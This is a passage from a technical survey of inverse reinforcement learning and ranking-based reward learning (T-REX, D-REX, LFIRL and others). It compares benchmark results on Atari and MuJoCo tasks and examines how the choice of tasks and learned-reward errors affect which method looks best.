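The loss is the sum of −log P over all the pairs, where P is the probability the network gives to the correct ranking. If it predicts returns of 3 and 2 for two pieces, the probability that the first is better is e³/(e³ + e²) ≈ 0.73. The pair adds 0.31 to the loss if the first piece came from the better game and 1.31 if it didn't. Training therefore widens the gap between the predicted returns when their order is right and pushes them toward the opposite order when it is wrong.

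A ranking can rule out rewards that are consistent with perfect behaviour. In the five-cell corridor, a reward equal to the cell number makes going east optimal, just as the true reward does. In one bad run of ten steps, the agent moves back and forth between cells 3 and 4 and never reaches the goal. In another, it wastes time at the west wall and reaches cell 5 only on the last step. The second run has the higher true return, 1 against 0, but a lower total under the cell-number reward, 23 against 35. A learner given the correct ranking of the two runs can therefore reject the cell-number reward.

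*Better-than-Demonstrator Imitation Learning via Automatically-Ranked Demonstrations* (Brown, Goo and Niekum, 2019) proves more generally that, when rewards are linear in some features, a complete ranking of all policies leaves no more possible rewards than knowing the best policy does. It also shows that, under simplifying assumptions, each randomly chosen comparison halves the set of wrong rewards that remain, so seven comparisons would remove about 99% of them. Comparisons between 12 games from one training run are probably less informative than random ones, because many of them rule out the same rewards.

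### Scores against the best demonstration

The table shows T-REX's scores when the rankings came from the true scores and when they came from human judgements. GAIL received ten games from the best demonstrator, including the actions. Each T-REX figure is the average over 30 games for the best of three training runs.

| Game | Best demonstration | T-REX, true ranking | T-REX, human ranking | GAIL |
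|---|---|---|---|---|
| Beam Rider | 1,332 | 3,336 | 3,457 | 356 |
| Breakout | 32 | 221 | 253 | 0.3 |
| Enduro | 84 | 587 | 0.03 | 0.3 |
| Hero | 13,235 | 0 | 2.5 | 0 |
| Pong | −6 | −2 | −13 | −21 |
| Q*bert | 800 | 32,346 | 66,082 | 0 |
| Seaquest | 600 | 747 | 655 | 0 |
| Space Invaders | 600 | 1,033 | 1,005 | 370 |

Given the true ranking of the demonstrations, T-REX beat the best one in seven of the eight games and scored more than twice as much in four of them. T-REX doesn't use the demonstrator's actions, and a version of behavioural cloning that doesn't use them either scored below the average demonstration in every game. These results show that T-REX was not just copying. But T-REX's scores come from the best of three runs, and picking that run requires the true score, as tuning did in some of the locomotion tests.

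T-REX's demonstrations were also very weak, which made them much easier to beat than those in *Reward learning from human preferences and demonstrations in Atari*. In that paper, Ibarz, Leike and colleagues (2018) trained agents on both demonstrations and preferences collected during training. By Brown and colleagues' count, this method beat its own best demonstration in only three of nine games, even with 3,400 preference labels, but it scored higher than T-REX in four of the seven games for which both have results. In Seaquest, its best demonstration scored 101,120, while T-REX's best demonstration scored 600.

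Brown and colleagues also examined the learned rewards more directly, using extrapolation plots that compare an episode's true score with its total learned reward, both for the demonstrations and for much better episodes the learner had never seen. The two rose together in Beam Rider, Breakout, Enduro, Seaquest and Space Invaders, but the relationship was weaker in the other three games. In Pong, the learned reward favoured long episodes with no clear winner.

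The unusual results in Q*bert suggest that an agent can far outscore its demonstrator without an accurate reward. The learned reward predicted the true score poorly, but the agent scored 40 times as much as the best demonstration. It had found a repeatable trick that none of the demonstrations contained, luring an enemy called Coily off the edge of the board.

### What the ranking gives away

Ranking demonstrations by true score gives the learner information about the true reward that imitation methods never receive. It is a small amount, at most 29 bits for 12 demonstrations, but it directly concerns the reward the learner has to infer. Differences in performance between T-REX, which uses the ranking, and GAIL, which does not, may therefore partly reflect their different inputs.

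Brown and colleagues tested how accurate the ranking must be by swapping neighbouring demonstrations in Hopper. T-REX performed well until about 15% of the pairs were in the wrong order. It also did about as well on most of the locomotion tests when they ranked the demonstrations by when the agent had produced them during training, assuming that later ones were better. This ranking requires no scores, although the agent had trained on the true reward.

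For the human rankings, online workers watched pairs of Atari demonstrations and picked the better player. Brown and colleagues collected six votes per pair and used the most common answer. These answers agreed with the true scores for 59% to 88% of the pairs, depending on the game, and T-REX still beat the best demonstration in five games. In Enduro, where agreement was lowest, its score fell from 587 to almost zero. In Q*bert, its score doubled even though about a quarter of the labels were wrong, which again suggests that the Q*bert score is a poor measure of the reward's quality.

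T-REX also learned from demonstrations by human novices, ranked by true score. It beat the best demonstration in Q*bert, Space Invaders and Video Pinball but not in Ms Pacman or Montezuma's Revenge, where the player has to navigate a maze and balance several goals.

The screen can also leak information about the score. If the score were visible, the network could learn to read it, for instance by counting its digits. Brown and colleagues covered the score and other displays that show progress, such as the number of enemy ships left in Beam Rider and the car's position in Enduro. But progress was still visible in the game itself. In Breakout, every missing brick has already earned points, and the learned reward was highest for a screen with many bricks gone.

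T-REX's method of selecting training pairs may add to this, because the piece from the better game never starts earlier than the piece from the worse one. A network that only measured how long a game had been running would therefore get most pairs right. Brown and colleagues found that this rule improved performance, and they suggest that it encourages rewards that increase as the game progresses. Such rewards are useful for training an agent, but the rule makes accuracy on these pairs weak evidence that the network has learned what earns points.

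### Making a ranking out of noise

Brown and colleagues then removed the need for anyone to rank the demonstrations. Their second method, disturbance-based reward extrapolation (D-REX), trains a clone to imitate a partly trained agent from ten of its unranked games. The clone then plays 20 games at each of five noise levels, taking a random action 2%, 25%, 50%, 75% or 100% of the time. D-REX ranks these 100 games by noise level, on the assumption that less noise means better play, and uses T-REX to learn a reward from the ranked games.

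This works only if the clone plays better than random and gets steadily worse as the noise increases. Brown and colleagues checked both conditions on seven Atari games and two locomotion tasks, and found that average performance fell almost steadily. *Imitating the Imperfect* (2026) objects that this may not be true in more complex tasks.

D-REX's ranking contains no information from the true score, so the objection about leaks applies less to it than to T-REX. In early tests, however, the learned reward function often gave the agent a small reward for staying alive, and some agents sat at the start screen collecting it indefinitely. Brown and colleagues therefore added four recordings of a player doing nothing and ranked them last, which they acknowledge builds in some knowledge of the games.

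### One point for every step

T-REX is biased towards long games. It usually compares segments of equal length, so adding the same number to every reward changes both totals equally and leaves the loss unchanged. The ranking therefore can't determine whether an ordinary step should earn a positive or a negative reward. Before training the agent, both methods pass the learned reward through a function that squeezes it between 0 and 1. Every step then earns a positive reward, which creates the termination bias seen in Hopper.

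In many games a longer life also means a higher score. Burda, Edwards and colleagues (2018), in *Large-Scale Study of Curiosity-Driven Learning*, had already pointed out that a reward of +1 per step is enough for a high score in Breakout. The D-REX paper includes this baseline, with the same training setup as D-REX:

| Game | Best demonstration | D-REX | +1 per step |
|---|---|---|---|
| Beam Rider | 2,216 | 7,220 | 5,584 |
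| Breakout | 59 | 95 | 69 |
| Enduro | 134 | 248 | 0 |
| Pong | 14 | −10 | −5 |
| Q*bert | 850 | 22,544 | 17,074 |
| Seaquest | 720 | 801 | 1 |
| Space Invaders | 930 | 1,123 | 624 |

An agent trained with a constant reward outscores the best demonstration in Beam Rider, Breakout and Q*bert, without using any demonstrations. The T-REX experiments used weaker demonstrations, and the constant-reward agent would beat the best of those in five of these seven games. In Beam Rider it also scored higher than T-REX, by 5,584 to 3,336. The two papers ran their agents separately, but both used the same PPO code with default settings and 50 million frames.

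Brown and colleagues conclude that D-REX learned more than a survival bonus, since it did better than the constant reward in every game except Pong. The evidence is much stronger in some games than in others. In Enduro and Seaquest, a player can prolong the game indefinitely by doing nothing, so an agent rewarded only for surviving scores almost nothing. D-REX beat the best demonstration in both, though only by 11% in Seaquest. T-REX scored 587 points in Enduro, seven times the best demonstration, which is perhaps the clearest sign in either paper that an agent learned something about the goal from a ranking. In Q*bert, however, the constant reward alone would have produced most of D-REX's advantage over the demonstrator.

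### Curiosity can also beat the demonstrator

Curiosity, like survival, is a simple reward that happens to fit these games. Burda and colleagues trained agents purely on curiosity, rewarding steps whose outcomes were hard to predict. They removed the signal that a game has ended so the agents couldn't exploit it. One version scored higher than random play in 75% of 48 Atari games. In Breakout, a curious agent has reasons to keep playing and hit more bricks, because hitting them creates unfamiliar patterns and losing the game brings back the familiar starting screen.

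*Beyond-Expert Performance with Limited Demonstrations* (Zhao, Yu and colleagues, 2025) presents ILDE, a method that adds three rewards together. The first comes from a discriminator and encourages imitation. The second encourages the agent to visit states unlike its other recent ones. The third, a form of curiosity, is high when the game does something that a model trained on the demonstration did not predict. In the test, the learner received only a tenth of the expert's play up to its first lost life.

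ILDE beat the expert in all six test games and averaged 5.33 times the expert's score. Without the imitation reward, it beat the expert in five games and averaged 4.71 times the expert's score. With only the imitation reward, it beat the expert in one game and averaged 0.37 times the expert's score. In Beam Rider, removing the imitation reward did not change the average score of 11,453.

The version without the imitation reward still used the demonstration, but mainly to identify what was no longer new. Zhao and colleagues acknowledge that ILDE succeeds partly because game scores align with the search for novelty. Its gains on MuJoCo tasks were smaller.

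Beating every demonstration is good evidence that an agent learned something other than the demonstrator's behaviour. In Atari, that could be the demonstrator's goal or a general preference for survival or novelty. A tester can distinguish these by comparing the learned reward with a simple survival reward and a simple novelty reward, just as D4RL results need a comparison with wrong rewards.

### Accurate on recordings, wrong when optimised

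The extrapolation plots avoid some of these problems, because they compare the learned reward with the true score without training an agent on the learned reward. But episode length can confound the comparison. If most of the learned rewards are positive, longer episodes get higher totals, and in many games they also have higher true scores. The unseen episodes in the D-REX plots also come from agents trained longer on the true score, and an agent trained on the *learned* reward may reach quite different states.

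Tien, He and colleagues (2022), in *Causal Confusion and Reward Misidentification in Preference-Based Reward Learning*, studied this problem in simulated robot arms. They created demonstrations of varying quality by adding noise to an expert, much as D-REX adds noise to a clone, and ranked every pair by true return. With 324 demonstrations, this gave 52,326 comparisons. They then trained one policy on the learned reward and another on the true reward:

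| Task | Accuracy on new pairs | Success, learned reward | Success, true reward | Learned return of the two policies |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Reach a target | 96.6% | 10% | 83% | 45.0 and 3.4 |
| Feed a patient | 97.6% | 60% | 99% | 277.2 and 124.0 |
| Scratch an itch | 92.8% | 1% | 97% | 16.6 and 10.3 |

The learned rewards ranked new demonstrations almost perfectly, but the policies trained on them did badly. In each task, the failing policy collected more learned reward than the successful one, so the policy training did not cause the failure.

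In the feeding task, nearly all the demonstrations approached the patient's mouth from the front. The network learned to reward a lower *signed* distance between spoon and mouth, which keeps falling as the spoon moves past the mouth and behind the head. In the reaching task, faster joint movement was associated with slightly higher rewards in the demonstrations, so the arm learned to spin. Both learned rewards were accurate on the recorded behaviour but not on the behaviour that resulted from optimizing them.

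Noisy labels could make this worse without lowering the measured accuracy. Tien and colleagues measured the EPIC distance between learned rewards and the true one, where lower is better. For the feeding task, the reward learned from noisy preferences was closer to the true reward than the one learned from perfect preferences on the states in the demonstrations (0.136 against 0.165), but further from it on the states that the trained policies visited (0.164 against 0.130).

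Tien and colleagues tried to fix this by collecting more preferences about what the new policy did, but after 50 rounds the policies still did badly. Removing inputs unrelated to the reward helped a lot in the reaching task, but an Atari learner that sees raw pixels has thousands of such inputs and no list of which ones to remove. HalfCheetah was an exception, because the learned reward was roughly right with enough comparisons. Tien and colleagues attribute this to its simple reward, which depends mostly on forward speed.

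These experiments show that a close match on recorded games can't establish that a learned reward is good enough to optimise. They don't show that the Atari rewards were wrong in the same way, and the high scores in Enduro and Breakout suggest that some were good enough. In early D-REX tests, agents that sat at the start screen had found a similar gap between the learned reward and the game.

One possible safeguard is to learn many rewards instead of one. In *Safe Imitation Learning via Fast Bayesian Reward Inference from Preferences*, Brown, Coleman and colleagues (2020) compress each frame into a few features, then draw 100,000 rewards that fit the ranked Atari demonstrations in five minutes on a laptop. If a policy does well under some of these rewards and badly under others, it may be exploiting an error.

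### Atari in 2025 and 2026

Researchers still often compare new methods with T-REX and D-REX. *SPLASH!* (2025) uses D-REX as its main benchmark for learning from poor demonstrations. It suggests that T-REX fails in Hero and Montezuma's Revenge partly because different sections of a long game are hard to compare. Play in one room of a maze may look nothing like play in another, and a ranking of whole games doesn't show which section was played better. *Learning from Preferences and Mixed Demonstrations in General Settings* (Brown, Ek and Mullins, 2025) combines preferences with ranked demonstrations, including deliberately bad ones, and finds that a mixture often works better than one kind of feedback.

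Other recent work has returned to expert demonstrations without rankings. Bajgar, Tisnikar and colleagues (2026), in *Q-based Variational Inverse Reinforcement Learning*, introduced QVIRL, which learns a probability distribution over rewards and can do so from raw pixels. They tested it on Pong and Space Invaders with 20 expert games each. The strongest competitor was IQ-Learn, an imitation method that learns the value of each action:

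| Game | Cloning | IQ-Learn | QVIRL |
|---|---|---|---|
| Pong | 19.1 | 20.0 | 19.7 |
| Space Invaders | 597 | 740 | 701 |

Pixel inputs are clearly no longer the obstacle they were in 2018, at least in these two games. But cloning already scores close to Pong's maximum of 21, which leaves almost no room for a better method to improve on it. Bajgar and colleagues present the Atari results mainly as evidence that QVIRL can handle large inputs. They checked the learned rewards in 8×8 gridworlds, where a cell's true reward fell within QVIRL's 90% range of plausible values 90% of the time.

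## How much does the choice of tasks decide which algorithm looks best?

Dropping a single task from the original AIRL experiments changes which algorithm comes out ahead. Fu and colleagues compared AIRL with GAIL on four tasks and also printed the returns of a random policy and of the expert. On a scale where a random policy scores 0 and the expert scores 1, the results are:

| Method | Pendulum | Ant | Swimmer | HalfCheetah | Mean of four | Mean without HalfCheetah |
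|---|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| GAIL | 0.90 | 0.89 | 0.99 | 0.80 | 0.90 | 0.93 |
| AIRL | 0.95 | 0.82 | 0.99 | 1.03 | 0.95 | 0.92 |

AIRL has the best mean score across all four tasks, but GAIL has the best mean across the other three if HalfCheetah is dropped. The paper reports a random-policy return of +988.4 on HalfCheetah, which may be a sign error, since random torques should reduce the reward without moving the body far. With −988.4, the HalfCheetah scores become 0.94 for GAIL and 1.01 for AIRL, and AIRL's lead on the four-task mean shrinks to 0.94 against 0.93. GAIL still leads if HalfCheetah is dropped, and it also leads, very narrowly, if Pendulum is dropped instead.

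Fu and colleagues did not claim that either of the two was better, but in many later papers researchers do claim a winner, based on a handful of tasks they chose themselves.

### Two versions of Hopper

The ranking can also depend on which version of a task a researcher uses. *Can we hop in general?* (Voelcker, Hussing and Eaton, 2024) compared algorithms on two well-known versions of the Hopper task. The study concerns ordinary reinforcement learning, where the algorithm is given the true reward, rather than IRL.

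One hopper comes from OpenAI Gym and the other from the DeepMind Control Suite, a similar collection of tasks. Both run on MuJoCo and have to hop forward. The DeepMind hopper has one more joint, its reward always lies between 0 and 1, and its episodes last 1,000 steps even if it falls over. The researchers also made a third version, a Gym hopper whose episodes don't end early, and ran each algorithm with 30 random seeds.

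SAC solved the Gym version of the hopper task but struggled with the DeepMind one. MBPO and ALM, two algorithms that learn a model of the environment, did at least as well as SAC on the Gym version but earned no reward on the DeepMind one. Episodes can end early in the Gym version, but this explains only part of the difference. Without early endings, MBPO struggled on the Gym version, while SAC and ALM earned about as much as before.

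The fourth algorithm, DIAYN, gets no reward and tries to learn a set of behaviours that are easy to tell apart. In the original Gym experiments it learned a variety of movements. On the DeepMind hopper it mostly learned to fall into different poses and stay there, because a hopper that may lie on the ground for a whole episode can be distinctive without moving. Some of the variety that readers would credit to the algorithm therefore came from Gym's rule of ending the episode when the hopper falls.

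Voelcker and colleagues kept the published settings for all four algorithms, which may favour the Gym hopper because each algorithm was first published with results on it. But moderate tuning did not fix the poor results of MBPO or ALM on the DeepMind hopper. TD-MPC2, a newer algorithm that also learns a model, does well there, so the problem isn't common to all such algorithms.

Nobody has shown that the ranking of IRL methods changes in the same way. But most of these methods train a policy with an algorithm such as SAC, so they probably share some of its sensitivity to the task version.

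### When people give the demonstrations

The demonstrator is part of the task too. In *What Matters for Adversarial Imitation Learning?*, Orsini, Raichuk and colleagues (2021) trained more than 500,000 agents to compare over 50 design choices in methods like GAIL and AIRL. They used synthetic experts for the five usual locomotion tasks and three Adroit hand tasks, then repeated two of the hand tasks, opening a door and hammering a nail, with human demonstrations. They drew the settings at random and reported roughly the performance a researcher could expect after trying 13 configurations.

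AIRL's reward, log D − log(1 − D), worked best in every environment with synthetic demonstrations once termination bias was corrected, but GAIL's −log(1 − D) worked best with human demonstrations. Showing the discriminator the expert's actions as well as the states helped on most of the synthetic tasks and hurt performance on the human ones. The human demonstrations also needed smaller discriminators and stronger protection against overfitting.

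Orsini and colleagues suggest an explanation. The people sometimes paused, perhaps to think, and chose when to finish, while the learner's episodes always lasted 200 steps. The learner therefore may not be able to visit each state exactly as often as the people did. With a perfect discriminator, AIRL's formula gives an infinite penalty for visiting even one state that the expert never visits. GAIL's formula limits that penalty, so a mismatch that the learner can't avoid does less harm.

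The evidence comes from only two tasks, and their true rewards don't quite match what the people were trying to do. The door task gives the most reward when the door is fully open, but a person may stop slightly earlier. Still, changing only the demonstrator changed the preferred reward formula. A ranking based on synthetic experts is therefore a poor guide to which method will learn best from people.

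The study's score also affects which algorithm looks best, because it averages the true return over the course of training and so favours methods that learn quickly. AIRL's extra shaping term made little difference to this score, and building the policy's action probabilities into the discriminator lowered it, mainly with SAC. As the researchers point out, AIRL has these parts so that its reward will transfer, which their experiments did not test.

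### Loop-Free IRL and its six tasks

One recent paper leaves out the locomotion bodies altogether. Chen, Zhang and colleagues (2026), in *Loop-Free Inverse Reinforcement Learning via Sequential Value Recovery with Q-Score Matching*, introduced LFIRL, which learns a reward without repeatedly retraining a policy. It starts with a diffusion policy, a network trained to turn random noise into the expert's actions step by step. This network shows in which direction a slightly wrong action should move to look more like the expert's. For a noisy expert who chooses actions with probability proportional to exp(Q(s, a)/ε), that direction also reveals how Q changes with the action:

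∇ₐ log π(a | s) = (1/ε) ∇ₐ Q(s, a).

LFIRL then works in three stages:

1. Fit a function Q whose slopes match these directions and which rates the expert's actions above slightly altered ones. Compute from it the value V(s) of each state.
2. Choose an offset b(s) for each state and add it to both Q and V, because the slopes don't determine how good one state is compared with another.
3. Train the reward to match Q(s, a) − γV(s′).

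The tasks are three sizes of PointMaze, where a point has to reach a goal; Franka Kitchen, where a robot arm has to complete four subtasks; Push-T, where the agent pushes a T-shaped block into position; and Adroit's pen task. For the mazes and the kitchen, the researchers trained a new SAC policy on each learned reward and measured the policy's success. For Push-T and the pen, they took equal numbers of good and bad trajectories and checked how often they could tell the two apart using each learned reward.

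They also compared the learned rewards with the true rewards on the same states and actions. These are the Pearson correlations for LFIRL and four of the eight other methods. DIFO and DRAIL are adversarial methods that use a diffusion model as the discriminator.

| Method | Small maze | Medium maze | Large maze | Kitchen | Push-T | Pen | Mean |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| LFIRL | 0.83 | 0.76 | 0.84 | 0.67 | 0.72 | 0.79 | 0.77 |
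| ML-IRL | 0.78 | 0.67 | 0.64 | 0.63 | 0.66 | 0.78 | 0.69 |
| DIFO | 0.69 | 0.53 | 0.68 | 0.61 | 0.83 | 0.71 | 0.68 |
| AIRL | 0.65 | 0.63 | 0.77 | 0.44 | 0.69 | 0.75 | 0.66 |
| DRAIL | 0.67 | 0.74 | 0.69 | 0.56 | 0.51 | 0.63 | 0.63 |

LFIRL keeps the highest mean whichever single task we drop, so its lead depends less on the choice of tasks than AIRL's lead over GAIL does. The order of the older methods is much less stable, since each of the four in the table is the best of the eight on at least one task. Rankings also depend on the measure. In the small maze, AIRL ranks seventh of the nine methods by Pearson correlation but second by Spearman correlation, which compares only the order of the rewards.

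The correlations could favour one method over another because reward shaping can lower them. Adding b to Q and V changes the reward by b(s) − γb(s′), which is reward shaping with potential −b. LFIRL chooses b mainly by keeping the rewards small and requiring a value of zero once a task is over. Pearson correlation ignores scale and added constants but not shaping, so another method could learn a harmless shaped version of the true reward and still get a low score. The EPIC distance avoids this problem, as does evaluating the policies trained in the mazes and the kitchen.

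Offline ML-IRL's reward had a correlation of 0.45 with the true reward, but it sorted only 43% of the Push-T trajectories correctly, which is worse than chance. Even high sorting accuracy does not guarantee a good policy. In the simulated feeding task, a reward that was accurate on recordings trained a bad one.

### Sixteen papers from 2025 and 2026

We looked at which tasks researchers now choose in a sample of 16 papers, drawn from 16 searches of the preprint server arXiv for work on IRL dated January 2025 to November 2026. The sample isn't random. It includes general methods that learn a reward from demonstrations and name their test tasks, and leaves out surveys and applications to a single field. A dash in the table below means only that the search didn't find that detail, so the counts of papers that score the reward are minimums.

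At least seven of the papers compare a learned reward with the true one. *Inverse Reinforcement Learning via Convex Optimization* (2025) does so in a 16×16 grid where the learner receives the expert's whole policy. The learned reward has a cosine similarity of 0.85 with the true one, where a random reward would score about 0, and the two lead to the same action in 94% of states. *Scalable Multi-Task Inverse Reinforcement Learning* reports correlations separately for states visited in a task and states that aren't, which shows whether a reward is accurate only along the demonstrated routes.

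*Latent Wasserstein Adversarial Imitation Learning* (2026) shows maps of the learned and true rewards in a small maze. The true reward is 1 within half a metre of the goal and 0 elsewhere. An agent trained on the learned reward did better than one trained on the true reward, probably because the learned reward guides the agent before it reaches the goal. In a task like this, a learned reward can be useful for training without matching the true reward.

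Three more papers, all on offline IRL, train a policy on the learned reward. Park trains it in the simulator. *TROFI* (Sestini, Bergdahl and colleagues, 2025) learns from ranked recordings. It performs about as well on D4RL as training on the true reward, but that is informative only on datasets where training on a wrong reward gives poor results. *SR-Reward* (2025) also uses ManiSkill2, a set of robot manipulation tasks.

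Human demonstrations come without a true reward to compare against, so *Inverse Reinforcement Learning with State-Dependent Foresight for Human Decision-Making* (2026) compares learned rewards with each other, using data from 52 people in a pedestrian task. For 46 of them, the rewards from the paper's new method differed more from standard AIRL's rewards than from each other across random seeds. The two methods therefore infer different rewards from the same person, but the comparison can't show which is closer to the person's own.

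The search found no score for the learned reward itself in the other five papers. *Online World Modeling Enables Real-World Inverse Reinforcement Learning from Observation* (2026) measures how often a robot pushes or places an object successfully. *Understanding Inverse Reinforcement Learning under Overparameterization* (2025) reports results on MuJoCo tasks with one expert trajectory each. *Nonparametric Bayesian Inverse Reinforcement Learning with Data-Parallel Gibbs Sampling* (2026) mixes demonstrations from experts with different rewards. *GRACE* (2025) writes its reward as a short, readable program.

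| Paper | Environments | Tasks | Demonstrations | Score for the reward |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| *Inverse Reinforcement Learning with State-Dependent Foresight for Human Decision-Making* | Pedestrian, highway | 2 | 52 people (pedestrian task) | Agreement between learned rewards |
| *Scalable Multi-Task Inverse Reinforcement Learning* | FourRooms, highway, recommendations | 3 | Synthetic | Correlation with true reward |
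| Chen, Zhang and colleagues (LFIRL) | PointMaze, Franka Kitchen, Push-T, Adroit | 6 | — | Correlation, sorting of trajectories, new policy |
| Bajgar and colleagues | Grids, Lunar Lander, highway, Atari | 5 | Expert runs | Comparison with true reward in grids |
| *Nonparametric Bayesian Inverse Reinforcement Learning with Data-Parallel Gibbs Sampling* | Objectworld | 1 | Synthetic, two or three types | — |
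| *Latent Wasserstein Adversarial Imitation Learning* | Maze2D, continuous control | Several | — | Maps side by side |
| *Online World Modeling Enables Real-World Inverse Reinforcement Learning from Observation* | Gymnasium, pushing, pick and place | Several | 50 synthetic (Gymnasium) | — |
| Park | Four MuJoCo bodies | 4 | Taken from the GAIL experiments | New policy |
| Wu and colleagues | Small MDPs, three MuJoCo bodies, neurobehavioural data | 5 | Synthetic and recorded | Comparison with true reward |
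| *GRACE* | Hopper and possibly others | — | — | — |
| Chen and colleagues (PIRO) | Five MuJoCo bodies, AntMaze, Adroit, grid, LunarLander | 11 | Earlier papers and Minari | Maps side by side in the grid |
| Sestini and colleagues | D4RL | Several | Ranked recordings | New policy |
| *Recursive Deep Inverse Reinforcement Learning* | CartPole, MountainCar, three MuJoCo bodies | 5 | One synthetic run per task | — |
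| *Understanding Inverse Reinforcement Learning under Overparameterization* | MuJoCo | Several | One expert run per task | — |
| *SR-Reward* | D4RL, ManiSkill2 | Several | Offline datasets | New policy |
| *Inverse Reinforcement Learning via Convex Optimization* | 16×16 grid and one other | 2 | Whole optimal policy | Cosine similarity |

At least five of the 16 papers use Hopper. Two of them, on PIRO and DistIRL, also compare a learned reward with the true one, but mostly in small grids. Researchers tend to check the reward in environments where it is easy to display, and to compare returns in those where many other methods already have published scores.

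### How a set of tasks can favour a method

Authors naturally test a new method on the problem it was built for. The risk penalties in the DistIRL experiments suit a method that models risk, just as Objectworld was designed to be hard for linear methods. Push-T comes from the work that introduced diffusion policies, on which LFIRL depends. Such tests show that an idea works under favourable conditions, and the results are misleading only if a reader treats the average score as a general ranking.

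A task can also change a lot between papers while keeping its name. In the nonparametric paper's version of Objectworld, one type of expert likes cells whose nearest object is red and dislikes those whose nearest object is blue, while another type has the opposite preferences. These rewards are weighted sums of the features the learner receives, so a linear method can represent them exactly, which the original Objectworld was designed to prevent. The new version is a reasonable test of whether a learner can separate two kinds of expert, but success on it is only weak evidence that the learner can recover complicated rewards.

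Ceilings distort comparisons differently, by making small gaps look important. *SD2AIL* (Li, Fang and colleagues, 2025) reports an average return of 3,441 on Hopper, 89 more than the previous best method. If the hoppers trained by both methods stay upright for all 1,000 steps, that gap is a difference in speed of about 0.09 metres per second. Plain GAIL scored 3,536 in the PIRO experiments, which used a different set-up and expert, so changing the set-up can matter more than changing the method. Orsini and colleagues found that special techniques to keep the discriminator from overfitting made little or no difference on HalfCheetah, Hopper, Walker2d and Ant, but helped on Humanoid and the hand tasks. A researcher who tested only the four easier tasks would conclude that such techniques are unnecessary.

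Results on several locomotion bodies are also weaker evidence than results on the same number of unrelated tasks, because the locomotion tasks all reward moving forward. In the PIRO comparison, ML-IRL beats HyPE, an adversarial method that mixes expert data into its policy training, on all five bodies. But in all three ant mazes, where the goal is to reach a location, both HyPE and behavioural cloning beat ML-IRL. The five locomotion wins may therefore reflect a single strength, and the overall winner depends on how many bodies and mazes the comparison includes.

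The program that GRACE wrote for Hopper illustrates how a reward can fit this family of tasks. Its largest weight is on positive values of input number 5, which is forward speed in Gymnasium's numbering. Comments in the program justify the main terms by comparing where the expert's states usually lie with where the learner's often do. This method can identify forward speed because speed is the clearest difference between a good hopper and a bad one. It might miss a goal that is less obvious from the expert's states.

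Reusing demonstrations also makes results less independent of each other. Park took expert runs from the GAIL experiments of 2016, and the PIRO experiments took theirs from earlier papers on f-IRL and ML-IRL. If an expert has an unusual gait that is easy to copy, results improve in every paper that reuses its recordings. Several papers in the sample use only one trajectory per task. Repeating the training with five random seeds then shows how much the learner varies, but not how much the result would change with another demonstration.

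### The case for common tasks

When researchers reuse the same tasks, new results are easier to interpret beside older ones and mistakes are easier to notice. Other groups could discover how hard AIRL's ant result was to repeat only because they could run the same ant task. If every paper designed its own environments, readers could rarely tell whether a method was better or its tasks were easier. Sharing demonstrations also helps, because it removes differences between experts from the comparison.

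Computing time also matters in choosing tasks. In the LFIRL experiments, running each of the eight older methods once on Franka Kitchen took about 73 hours in total. Five runs of each, one after another, would take about 15 days, and Franka Kitchen is one of six tasks. A small group that uses a standard task can start from working code, known settings and published scores.

Voelcker and colleagues want researchers to study shared benchmarks rather than abandon them. They propose finding measurable properties that predict when a result will carry over from one task to another, and explaining in each paper why its tasks suit its question. For IRL, one such property would be how much worse an agent does with a wrong reward than with the true one.

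If a paper reports the scores of the random policy and the expert on every task, as Fu and colleagues did, any reader can, without running new experiments, drop a task and see whether the ranking of the algorithms changes.
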